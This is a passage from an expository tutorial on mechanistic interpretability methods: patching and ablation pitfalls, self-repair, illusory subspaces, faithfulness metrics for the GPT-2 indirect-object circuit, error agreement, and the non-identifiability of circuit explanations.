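where each term is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" in that run. If the difference is 3 in the intact run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0 after patching, the effect is 0.5. With this measure they detected both opposing heads. It also ignores any head that raises all names equally, which matters to the model but does not help it choose between Mary and John.

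The plan for the date neuron is to measure the logits of number tokens, but adding the same amount to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The researcher should therefore first subtract the average logit over the whole vocabulary, as Rushing and Nanda do.

Restoring several layers together can produce a peak in the effect that barely appears when each layer is restored alone. Zhang and Nanda compared the joint effect of restoring three, five or ten MLP layers with the sum of their separate effects, and found that the joint peak was 1.4 to 1.75 times as high. The layers may work together, or restoring all of them may keep corrupted information from re-entering between them. Either way, the result applies to the group and doesn't show that a single layer, such as layer 16, stores the fact.

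### When later components make up for the loss

A component's direct effect is what it adds to the answer's logit through the residual stream. Its total effect is how much the logit changes when the component is ablated and everything after it can react. The total effect can be small even when the direct effect is large, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since the ablation may also break whatever relied on the component.

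McGrath and colleagues found that ablating a layer often lowers the answer's logit by less than the layer had been adding to it. They ablated each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a given athlete plays. When they removed one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, which they named the Hydra effect. Some later MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablating a layer that had been adding 2.0 would lower the logit by only about 0.6.

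At layer 23 of 32, the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in how much the later layers compensated. They compensated even though the model had been trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and that researchers had suspected of causing such backups.

Removing a whole attention layer is drastic, so Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads, and used ordinary text instead of a set of facts. They defined

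self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and the logit falls by only 0.2 when the head is replaced, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" reports self-repair for many later-layer heads across several families of models. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so replacing the head raised the correct token's logit.

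The rescaling step can produce some of this repair without any backup component. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and ablating the head shortens the stream enough that rescaling enlarges everything left by 2%. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they regard the figure as a rough guide.

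Another part comes from neurons that partly cancel what earlier components write. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect, but different prompts involved different neurons. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

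So after a null result from ablation, the researcher should also measure the head's direct effect. If it is large but ablating the head changes little, something has compensated, and she should not call the head unimportant. If both effects are small, the head is more likely to be idle, although a head that works only through later layers would also have no direct effect. She can also hold the rescaling factor at its normal value during the ablation, or remove the suspected backup at the same time. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment that disabled the backup too, in mice preparing a movement. After researchers briefly silenced the planning area in one half of the brain, its activity soon returned to the planned pattern. When they silenced both halves, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Each half could keep the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing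 one half alone could not have proved.

Self-repair is less of a threat to a search for the main parts of a circuit. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large fractional error leaves them ranked highest. Components near the cut-off are more likely to be wrongly included or excluded.

### An effect through a path the model does not normally use

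The opposite mistake is to conclude from a large effect that the component normally does the job. Researchers make this mistake most easily when they patch a direction in a component's activations and leave the rest unchanged.

Suppose a component has two activations, a and b. Activation a tracks the concept, with a value of 1 on one kind of input and −1 on the other, but nothing later in the network uses it. Changing b would change the output, but b is 0 on every input. Neither can carry the concept to the output, so patching a alone has no effect, and neither does patching b alone, since that replaces 0 with 0.

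Now patch along the diagonal, v = (a + b)/√2, from a source at (−1, 0) into a run at (1, 0). The rule is to move the run along v until its position in that direction matches the source's:

- position of the source along v: −1/√2
- position of the run along v: 1/√2
- distance to move: −1/√2 − 1/√2 = −√2
- patched activation: (1, 0) − √2 × (1/√2, 1/√2) = (0, −1)

The patch has set b to −1, a value it never normally takes, and the output moves as if the concept had changed. The patch turned a difference between the two inputs in a, which doesn't affect the output, into a change in b, which does. Patching the whole component would have given (−1, 0), leaving b at 0 and the output unchanged.

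Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a close match to this in GPT-2 small. In the sentences about Mary and John, certain heads pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers use this to pick the other name. Earlier work had found that an MLP layer between these two groups of heads contributes little. Makelov and colleagues ran distributed alignment search on that layer and on the residual stream just after it. This method adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the model's answer as intended.

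An MLP layer in this model has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space must cancel out and have no effect, like a in the example. Makelov and colleagues removed this disconnected part from the direction they had found and patched again. They did the same for the stream, removing the part that the name movers cannot read. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name (100% would leave it with none) and how often it flipped the answer.

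| What they patched | Preference lost | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the direction in the MLP layer removed nearly half the preference, while patching the whole layer slightly strengthened it. Removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the rest of the model eliminated most of the direction's effect. The direction in the residual stream passed the same tests. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching there because everything earlier layers write at that token must pass through the stream.

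The test sentences used names, objects, places and templates that the search had not used, so memorised examples do not explain these results. The most informative control replaced the layer's weights with random ones. The search still found a direction, with an even stronger effect, so its success with the original weights is little evidence about what the layer had learned.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

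Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop the search method, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They agree that such directions will be common in MLP layers, but regard them as part of how networks represent information. They argue that activations normally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a sound explanation may include some of that variation.

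Wu and colleagues try to show that the test would reject a direction everyone accepts. Their example, taken from the original paper, is a network with three hidden units. It copies its input x to the first and third units and keeps the second at 0. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x, so the third unit clearly carries the signal. They remove the disconnected part of that unit's direction, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction seems to fail the test.

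This calculation is flawed because the patching rule needs a direction of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling it would make the shortfall worse, but rescaling brings the output to exactly 5, so the genuine direction passes the test. The illusory direction, the diagonal between the first two units, also passes. This network's output depends on a single direction, so removing the disconnected part of any candidate leaves that same direction. The test therefore cannot distinguish genuine directions from illusory ones here, which supports Wu and colleagues' caution about relying on it but not the example they give.

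Their other objections concern the experiments. They consider flipping 4.2% of answers a null result, and note that the measure of lost preference can mislead. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers this to 0.5025, about half the preference is gone, but the probability has barely changed. The warning is fair, but GPT-2 small favoured the right name on these sentences by about 33 to 1 on average, and losing 46.7% of that preference (on the logit scale) lowers the odds to about 6 to 1. Their criticism of a further experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues had fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction fitted that way might only insert the other answer.

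The conference version of the paper, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), adds Atticus Geiger, a co-author of the reply, as an author. Its main text does not directly address the reply. It keeps the word "illusion" and adds that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection in the original paper. They acknowledged that the layer might contain two meaningful signals that normally cancel, in which case patching one would reveal something real. They thought this unlikely because the same argument would apply to every MLP layer between two communicating components, and because the effect also appeared with random weights.

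The random weights seem to me the better evidence, but much of the quarrel is about what the patch is for.

A dormant path is enough for changing the model's answer, but the claim that the model normally keeps the position of the names in this MLP layer needs more evidence than the patch provides. Wu and colleagues' own search also found little there, as its best direction flipped about 4% of answers, compared with 70% in the residual stream.

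### Where a fact is found and where it can be edited

The same geometry helps explain why *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase and colleagues, 2023) found that the layers where patching located a fact hardly predicted the layers where editing worked best. Meng and colleagues had used patching with noise to locate facts in the middle MLP layers, and then introduced ROME, which rewrites a fact by changing one layer's output weights. The successful edits seemed to confirm that the facts were stored in those layers, but Hase and colleagues found that ROME could also succeed in layers that did not seem to hold the fact.

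Makelov and colleagues point out that a ROME edit does nearly the same thing as patching along a direction. The edit measures how far the layer's activations lie along one direction and adds a proportional amount of another direction to the output. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they closely imitated ROME's edits by intervening on a single direction. After they removed the disconnected part of that direction, every intervention raised the probability of the new answer by less than 0.001. An edit can therefore work by opening a dormant path, whether or not the layer stored the fact.

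An edit is supposed to change the model, so this is not a defect. But the edit's success is not evidence of where the fact was stored. Conversely, intervening in the right place may have little effect. Agarwal and colleagues found the layers that write the sign in Phi-4, but intervening there rarely changed the sign.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

Researchers report most intervention effects as averages over many inputs. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal note by an interpretability researcher, describes two cases in which the average was misleading.

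In one case, an SAE feature seemed important for the sentences about Mary and John, but it was involved only when the names came in one of the two orders. In the other, adding a direction to a model's activations to steer its stated views on gun rights shifted the average smoothly, but a significant fraction of individual examples moved the wrong way.

The planned test of the date neuron could hide the same thing. Suppose the average drop in the number logits is exactly 0.3, the pass mark, and the effects are normally distributed with the expected standard deviation of 1. The number logits would then rise in 38% of the texts. Those rises would be real effects on those texts, because replacing the activation with a fixed average involves no randomness. The test would pass, but the claim that the neuron raises number logits "in any kind of text" would be false.

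*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* recommends reporting the variance of an effect alongside its mean. Plotting the effect for each text is better still, because a wide spread around one value and two separate groups can have the same variance. If the researcher suspects that the effect depends on some factor, such as whether the day comes before or after the month, she should name that factor in advance and compare the groups on new texts. She should not drop texts that don't fit until the rest agree, because that would produce a consistent result whether or not her claim was true.

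### Checks on an effect that looks real

Ablating almost any component does some damage, so the date neuron's effect should be compared with that of similar neurons. The researcher can pick 99 other neurons from the same layer that fire about as often and as strongly and have output weights of similar size, then ablate each one separately on the same texts. If ablating the date neuron lowers the number logits more than ablating any of the other 99, the rule from the random networks gives p = 1 ÷ 100 = 0.01. For a direction, the controls should be random directions whose ablation moves the activations equally far.

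She can also move the activation only part of the way, by a quarter, half and three quarters, from its value on a date to its value on dateless text. The number logits should fall further with each step. A jump at the end would suggest that she had pushed the model into an unusual state. But a smooth curve does not rule out a dormant path. In the two-dimensional example, half the patch gives (0.5, −0.5) and the whole patch gives (0, −1), so the output can change in proportion to the patch while b takes values it never has in normal use. To detect this, she has to check whether the patched activations, and what the component then writes to the stream, stay within their normal ranges.

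Side effects show how specific the intervention is. If ablating the neuron lowers number logits after "March" but worsens predictions of verbs and punctuation just as much, "raises numbers after months" describes only a small part of what the neuron does. A test of an edited fact should include the fact's consequences. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy. Makelov and colleagues cite studies in which edits often failed to carry over to related facts.

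Finally, texts used to choose the neuron, the layer or the strength of the intervention cannot also be used to confirm the effect. New sentences from the same template are a weak substitute for fresh texts. When Makelov and colleagues gave their search only a few names to learn from, overfitting became a problem.

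## Testing a whole circuit, including the model's mistakes

A claim about a circuit covers many components, so testing them one at a time can't show whether it is true. Every head in the circuit may matter, but the circuit may still lack something the model relies on. Researchers therefore switch off everything outside the circuit and compare the circuit's output with the full model's. The result depends on how they switch the rest off, how they average the scores, and whether they look separately at the inputs the model gets wrong.

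### The circuit for indirect objects

The sentences about Mary and John come from the best-known study of this kind, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The study tested how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object of "gave", so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The test sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference between the two logits was 3.56.

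They claim that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards any that appears twice and outputs the one that remains. Their circuit is made up of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, each acting at a particular position in the sentence.

| Group | Heads | Claimed job in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
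| Induction | 4 | Use that record to detect, at the second "John", that the name is a repeat |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect the repeat directly, by attending to the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry this signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
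| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that directly changed the difference between the two logits, then for heads that influenced those heads. They also tested some of the heads' claimed functions separately. To check that name movers copy names, they applied each head's weights to the model's internal representation of a name and looked at which tokens the result favoured. The name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

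They did not study the MLP blocks and left them on whenever they ran the circuit. The model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, so the circuit explains at most what the attention heads contribute.

### Faithful, complete and minimal

To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output over sentences from the same template that contain three different names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". This average still carries the information that a name should come next, but not which name appeared twice. They then applied three criteria, all based on the average difference between the two logits.

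The first is faithfulness, which asks whether the circuit does the task as well as the model. The circuit scored 3.10 against the model's 3.56, or 87%. Other studies also subtract the score of an empty circuit, in which every component they are testing has been ablated:

F = (circuit score − empty score) ÷ (model score − empty score)

If the empty circuit scored 0.56, for example, F would be (3.10 − 0.56) ÷ (3.56 − 0.56) = 0.85. An F of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty one, and an F of 1 means it matches the model's average. F can exceed 1 because a circuit may favour the right name more strongly than the model does.

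Completeness asks whether the circuit has left anything out. If either of two mechanisms is enough for a task, a circuit with only one of them would be perfectly faithful. To expose the omission, researchers can knock out that mechanism in both the circuit and the model, since the circuit will then fail while the model carries on. A circuit is complete if, for every set K of its heads, this difference is small:

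| score of circuit without K − score of model without K |

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole groups from the table, and subsets they built head by head to make the difference as large as possible. The random subsets and whole groups gave small differences, but the subsets built head by head gave differences of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire score.

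Minimality requires every head to affect the score in at least one situation, such as when the rest of its group is missing. Each of the 26 heads changed the score by at least 1% of the model's original score.

For comparison, they also tried a circuit with half as many heads. It left out the backup name movers and the two negative name movers, which push against the right answer. Its score was still within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's. Judged by faithfulness alone, it would have been the better explanation. Random knockouts showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete, but the deliberate search found about equally large gaps in both circuits.

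The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting which name appears twice, repeating the other name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the drink. GPT-2 small then rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. But once both names appear twice, the claimed algorithm has no name left to output. The model still rated the right name as more likely in 77% of cases, so it must be using something the algorithm omits.

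### Causal scrubbing

Knocking out everything outside a circuit tests whether the right components are in it, but not whether they do the jobs in the table. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, describes a way to test both. The researcher writes the explanation as a diagram that gives each relevant part of the model a job. If the diagram is right, then whenever two inputs give the same result for a part's job, that part's activations on one input can be swapped for its activations on the other. The researcher makes all such swaps at once and checks whether the model still shows the behaviour.

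In one of its examples, a model receives three numbers. According to the explanation, part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks the second, and part D checks whether either answer was yes. The third number and a further part, C, are irrelevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), the test could go like this:

1. D's answer should be yes. Pick another input at random for which it is also yes, such as (1, 9, 2).
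2. For that input, A's answer is no. Run A on a third input for which it is also no, such as (2, 8, 8), but take the second and third numbers from a random input, since A is supposed to ignore them.
3. B's answer for (1, 9, 2) is yes. Run B in the same way, with a new input for which it is yes.
4. Run C on any input at all.
5. Calculate D from these activations, and see whether the model's final output is still right for (5, 6, 7).

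The researcher repeats this for many inputs and averages the results. For IOI, one hypothesis might be that the S-inhibition heads pass on only the repeated name and its position. If so, their output in the sentence about the store should be interchangeable with their output in "When Anna and John went to the school, John gave a book to".

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that judges whether the brackets in a sequence are balanced. The full explanation recovered 72% of the model's performance, where 100% is the intact model's loss and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels. A simple explanation of induction heads in another small model recovered 35%. A revised version that let information flow through more pathways recovered 86%.

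These percentages are difficult to interpret. About 26% of the bracket sequences were balanced, so a model that ignored its input and always gave that probability would have a loss of 0.573, which is about 87% "recovered" on the same scale. The full explanation had a loss of 1.22, or 72% recovered. This comparison somewhat understates the quality of the explanation, because the loss heavily penalises a confident model for each mistake that the swaps cause. But 72% clearly doesn't mean that the explanation is 72% correct. A few months later, one of the researchers who developed the method wrote that they were "pretty confused" about what the numbers mean.

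Variengien, who helped find the IOI circuit, later applied causal scrubbing to it, again leaving the MLPs untouched. In a retrospective comment, a *Causal Scrubbing* author called the IOI results "mediocre".

A wrong explanation can also pass the test. If two properties always occur together in the data, like "doctor" and "male" in the translation example, the swaps can't separate them. An explanation can also seem to account for more of the model's performance than it does if it leaves out components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers.

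### The same circuit with different ablations

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then re-tested the IOI circuit, varying one choice at a time.

The original study described the circuit as a set of connections between heads, but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, at the positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%. This worried them because that version of the test most closely matched the original claim. Scores fell when they replaced activations with those from another sentence instead of an average, and when they ignored the specified positions. Scores were higher for sentences that mention the repeated name first.

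The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the difference between the two logits is 4.0 in the model and 3.0 in the circuit on one sentence, and 0.1 in the model and 1.0 in the circuit on another. Averaging the differences and then dividing gives 2.0 ÷ 2.05, or 98%. Dividing for each sentence first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. The circuit doesn't match the model on either sentence, but its errors nearly cancel in the first calculation. In the real data, a few sentences had scores of tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit was faithful on average but not on many individual sentences.

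Some of the variation is legitimate, because different ablations test different claims. With zero ablation, the circuit has to include the components that work out that a name should come next, whereas averages over similar sentences already supply that information. Miller and colleagues showed this in a tiny transformer that computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. The connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not when its value is copied from another input, which preserves it. Researchers had marked some circuit-finding algorithms as imperfect on this model because the reference circuit assumed zero ablation while the algorithms used copying. With a matching reference circuit, all three algorithms that Miller and colleagues tested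 scored perfectly.

A claim about a circuit's connections therefore has to be tested on those connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested circuits in Pythia models that copy a sequence of tokens. Keeping every outgoing connection of the circuit's components, instead of only the connections in the circuit, inflated the circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

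### Circuits as statistical hypotheses

How faithful is faithful enough? Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the judgement call with three pass-or-fail tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit should score higher than the model on about half of the prompts, which they took to mean between 40% and 60%.
- Independence: after they remove the circuit, the scores of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
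- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should do more damage than removing most connections from random paths that they add to the circuit for comparison.

They applied the tests to two circuits in transformers compiled from known programs and to four circuits found in trained models. The docstring circuit comes from a small transformer that fills in the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

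| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

Only the two circuits in GPT-2 small, IOI and greater-than, failed every test. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit and about half of those in the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

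A circuit that fails these strict tests isn't necessarily arbitrary. Both GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test when the data show no significant problem, so it may pass only because there were too few prompts to reveal one. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. The independence test doesn't allow for small imperfections, so almost any real circuit would fail it given enough prompts.

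They also found a problem with judging a circuit by how much damage removing it does. When they replaced activations with ones from altered prompts, knocking out the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than knocking out the whole model. The effect disappeared with zero ablation. A large drop in performance after removing a circuit can therefore be partly an artefact of the replacement values.

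### Prompts that the model gets wrong

A circuit can match the model's average score and still give different answers. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) lists the prompts on which circuits differed most from their models. One prompt contains a Python function whose last four arguments are "context", "user", "tag" and "error". After the documentation for "context" and "user", the model correctly predicted "tag", but the docstring circuit predicted "result".

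In that case the model was right. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, asked what happens when it is wrong. They took the model's answer to be whichever option it preferred from a fixed list, which for IOI contains only the two names. Then they calculated two figures for each circuit:

- correct agreement = the share of prompts the model gets right on which the circuit gives the same answer
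- error agreement = the share of prompts the model gets wrong on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer

GPT-2 small made 884 errors on 100,000 test sentences. Zhang and colleagues tested the original circuit and circuits found by three algorithms. ACDC goes through the connections one by one and removes each one whose removal barely changes the output, EAP-IG estimates each connection's importance from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. All three are designed to match the model's whole output distribution, including where the model is wrong. The table shows the results when average activations were used as replacements.

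| IOI circuit | Size | F | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce about half of GPT-2 small's errors. The original circuit reproduces 15% of them and picks the right name in the other 85%. By these figures, it answers about 99.4% of all sentences correctly, slightly more than GPT-2 small's 99.1%.

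Replacing activations with those from another sentence raised the original circuit's error agreement to 40.6%, but its correct agreement fell to 91.2%. EAP-IG did best under this method, with 51.4% error agreement and 97.8% correct agreement, but its circuit was much larger.

Averages hide the problem because errors are rare. In a later test set of 26,000 sentences, the model made 225 errors. A circuit that reproduced none of those errors but agreed with the model everywhere else would match it on 25,775 sentences, or 99.1%. The average logit difference also hides the problem. If a circuit favoured the right name by 2.0 on each of those 225 sentences while the model favoured the wrong one by 0.5, the average would change by only 2.5 × 225 ÷ 26,000, or about 0.02.

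The comparison by Zhang and colleagues covers only errors in which the model chooses the wrong one of the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets only 79.7% of IOI prompts right, which suggests that the paper also counts predictions of other words, such as "the" or "them", as errors.

### Are the errors just close calls?

A less troubling explanation for low error agreement is that the model's two logits may be nearly equal when it gets a sentence wrong, so even a small inaccuracy in the circuit flips the answer. To test this, Zhang and colleagues tried to pair each error with a correct answer whose margin was within 0.1 logits of the error's. They found matches for 805 of the 884 IOI errors.

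The gap hardly changed for the original circuit, which reproduced 94.9% of the matched correct answers and 14.8% of the matched errors. Close calls therefore can't explain why it fails on the errors, because it reproduces nearly all the close calls that the model gets right. For EAP-IG, the gap narrowed from 57 points to about 40.

On other tasks, margins explained more. Some of these tasks come from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which researchers introduced in 2025 to compare methods for finding circuits and causal variables. MIB's tasks include IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), which has an easier and a harder set. Researchers can tune their methods on MIB's public data, but it also has a private test set. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on MIB, in which combining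 several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well.

Zhang and colleagues tested EAP-IG circuits in six combinations of model and MIB task. On the harder ARC questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections in Llama-3.1 8B agreed with 80.0% of the model's correct answers and 54.9% of its errors. Among correct answers with margins matching those of the errors, agreement was 46.7%, lower than for the errors. On the easier questions, Gemma-2 2B circuits with 5–20% of the connections still agreed more often with correct answers than with errors after matching, by 15 to 21 percentage points. In subtraction, they could match only 20 of 56 errors, too few to conclude much.

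The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain the gap either. Gemma wrongly answered 38% of the harder ARC questions used to find the circuit, but the circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced 80.3% of Gemma's correct answers and only 54.4% of its errors.

MIB's summary score would not have revealed this. The score is the area under the curve of F against circuit size. For Gemma on these questions, it was 1.00, the score for a perfect match. But only circuits with 1% of the connections or fewer are small enough to be useful as explanations, and at the sizes Zhang and colleagues used, those circuits contribute less than 2% of the area.

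The docstring results show that a circuit can match the model's errors as often as its correct answers. The model gets 35% of these prompts wrong. The original eight-head circuit matched 77.1% of the model's correct answers and 35.8% of its errors. Random guessing among the 14 possible answers would match about 7% of the errors. The EAP-IG circuit matched 65.6% of the correct answers and 69.4% of the errors. A gap can also be small because the circuit matches fewer correct answers. When Zhang and colleagues took replacement activations from altered prompts, the original circuit's gap shrank from 41 points to 8, mainly because its agreement on correct answers dropped to 47.2%.

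### Adding back what the circuit left out

Zhang and colleagues first tried to improve error agreement on IOI without restoring particular heads. Giving errors half the total weight in ACDC's search raised error agreement from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered correct agreement from 98.7% to 91.0%. Replacement activations tailored to errors also helped, but raising the logit of the repeated name in every sentence reproduced at least as many errors, even though that adjustment makes the circuit wrong more often without explaining why the model was wrong.

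They then searched for heads missing from the original circuit. Each of the 3,574 candidates was a head at a certain kind of position, such as the last token or the first mention of a name. The search rewarded error agreement and penalised both added parts and losses in correct agreement. It added 63 parts, expanding the circuit from 26 to 89.

On the 26,000 held-out sentences, the enlarged circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, and 98.9% of its correct answers, down from 99.3%. That is 137 more errors and 106 fewer correct answers, so the circuit's overall agreement with the model rose only from 98.6% to 98.7%, too little to show the improvement on errors.

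Adding any 63 parts might help, so the first control was random additions with the same structure, which reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. The second control raised the repeated name's logit by a fixed amount, chosen to reduce correct agreement about as much as the 63 parts did, and reproduced only 20%. The selected heads therefore carry information about which sentences the model gets wrong. On 5,200 new sentences, correct agreement fell by 0.85 percentage points, more than the search's limit of 0.5, so the small loss on the first test set was partly luck.

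Zhang and colleagues also traced how the restored heads produce errors. In "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model wrongly ranks "Courtney" above "Sara". Some of the restored heads read the object, "bone", and alter the signal from the S-inhibition heads, so that the name movers attend more to the repeated name. When the researchers patched this altered signal into the original circuit, the circuit made 120 of the 137 newly reproduced errors.

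To test the role of the object, they replaced what the restored heads read from it with what those heads would have read from "snack". This corrected the answer in 107 of the 137 cases. When they repeated the swap but held the S-inhibition heads at their earlier values, 68 of those corrections disappeared. This means that much of the object's influence passes through the S-inhibition heads. The experiment doesn't identify what about "bone" misleads the model. It also covers only errors that the enlarged circuit reproduced, and a quarter of the model's errors remain unexplained.

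A second route begins in the first layer, where five restored heads change how the model represents the right name. Later, the name movers retrieve that name less strongly and the negative name movers retrieve it more strongly. Patching in this change alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

Reproducing a model's errors doesn't prove that a circuit has the right mechanism. For Qwen-2.5 0.5B on the harder ARC questions, Zhang and colleagues raised error agreement from 38.5% to 62.8% just by adding a fixed amount to the logit of each answer letter, and correct agreement rose too. The adjustment may capture the model's preference for certain letters, but it doesn't show which components cause that preference.

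The original circuit is still good evidence that a small set of heads can pick the right name when the other attention heads output only averages, but these results make it poor evidence that those heads determine which name GPT-2 small picks in a given sentence. For example, it doesn't help explain why the model chose "Courtney", because the circuit usually chooses "Sara".

Testing this on another circuit requires enough errors. If a model is wrong on 0.9% of prompts, a test set of 1,000 contains about nine errors, and the measured error agreement could easily be off by 30 percentage points. With 225 errors, the margin is about 5 to 7 points. The test is impossible for the greater-than circuit on the usual prompts, because GPT-2 small's top answer to them is always a valid year.

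## Choosing between explanations that all pass

A circuit that reproduces a model's errors as well as its correct answers has passed a demanding test, but a different circuit might pass it too. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of the right kind would determine its value. Explanations of networks are often non-identifiable, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit all the evidence from a test, and running the same test on more inputs does not help us choose between them.

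The XOR function, for example, outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. A network could compute it as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both give the same output for every input, so only evidence from inside the network could show which one it uses.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

Evidence from inside the network may not be enough to choose between explanations either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations and test them all. In their first example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each computed XOR perfectly.

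They first ran every possible part of the network with the rest removed, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR without error. Then they tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. If we count any activation above 0.5 as "on", the neuron is an OR gate. If we count only activations above 1.5, it is an AND gate. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

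They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. To test a match, they took an intermediate value from a run on another input, inserted it into both the algorithm and the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the outputs agree. They found 159 matches that scored 100%, including matches for both algorithms.

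As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and a set of neurons, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

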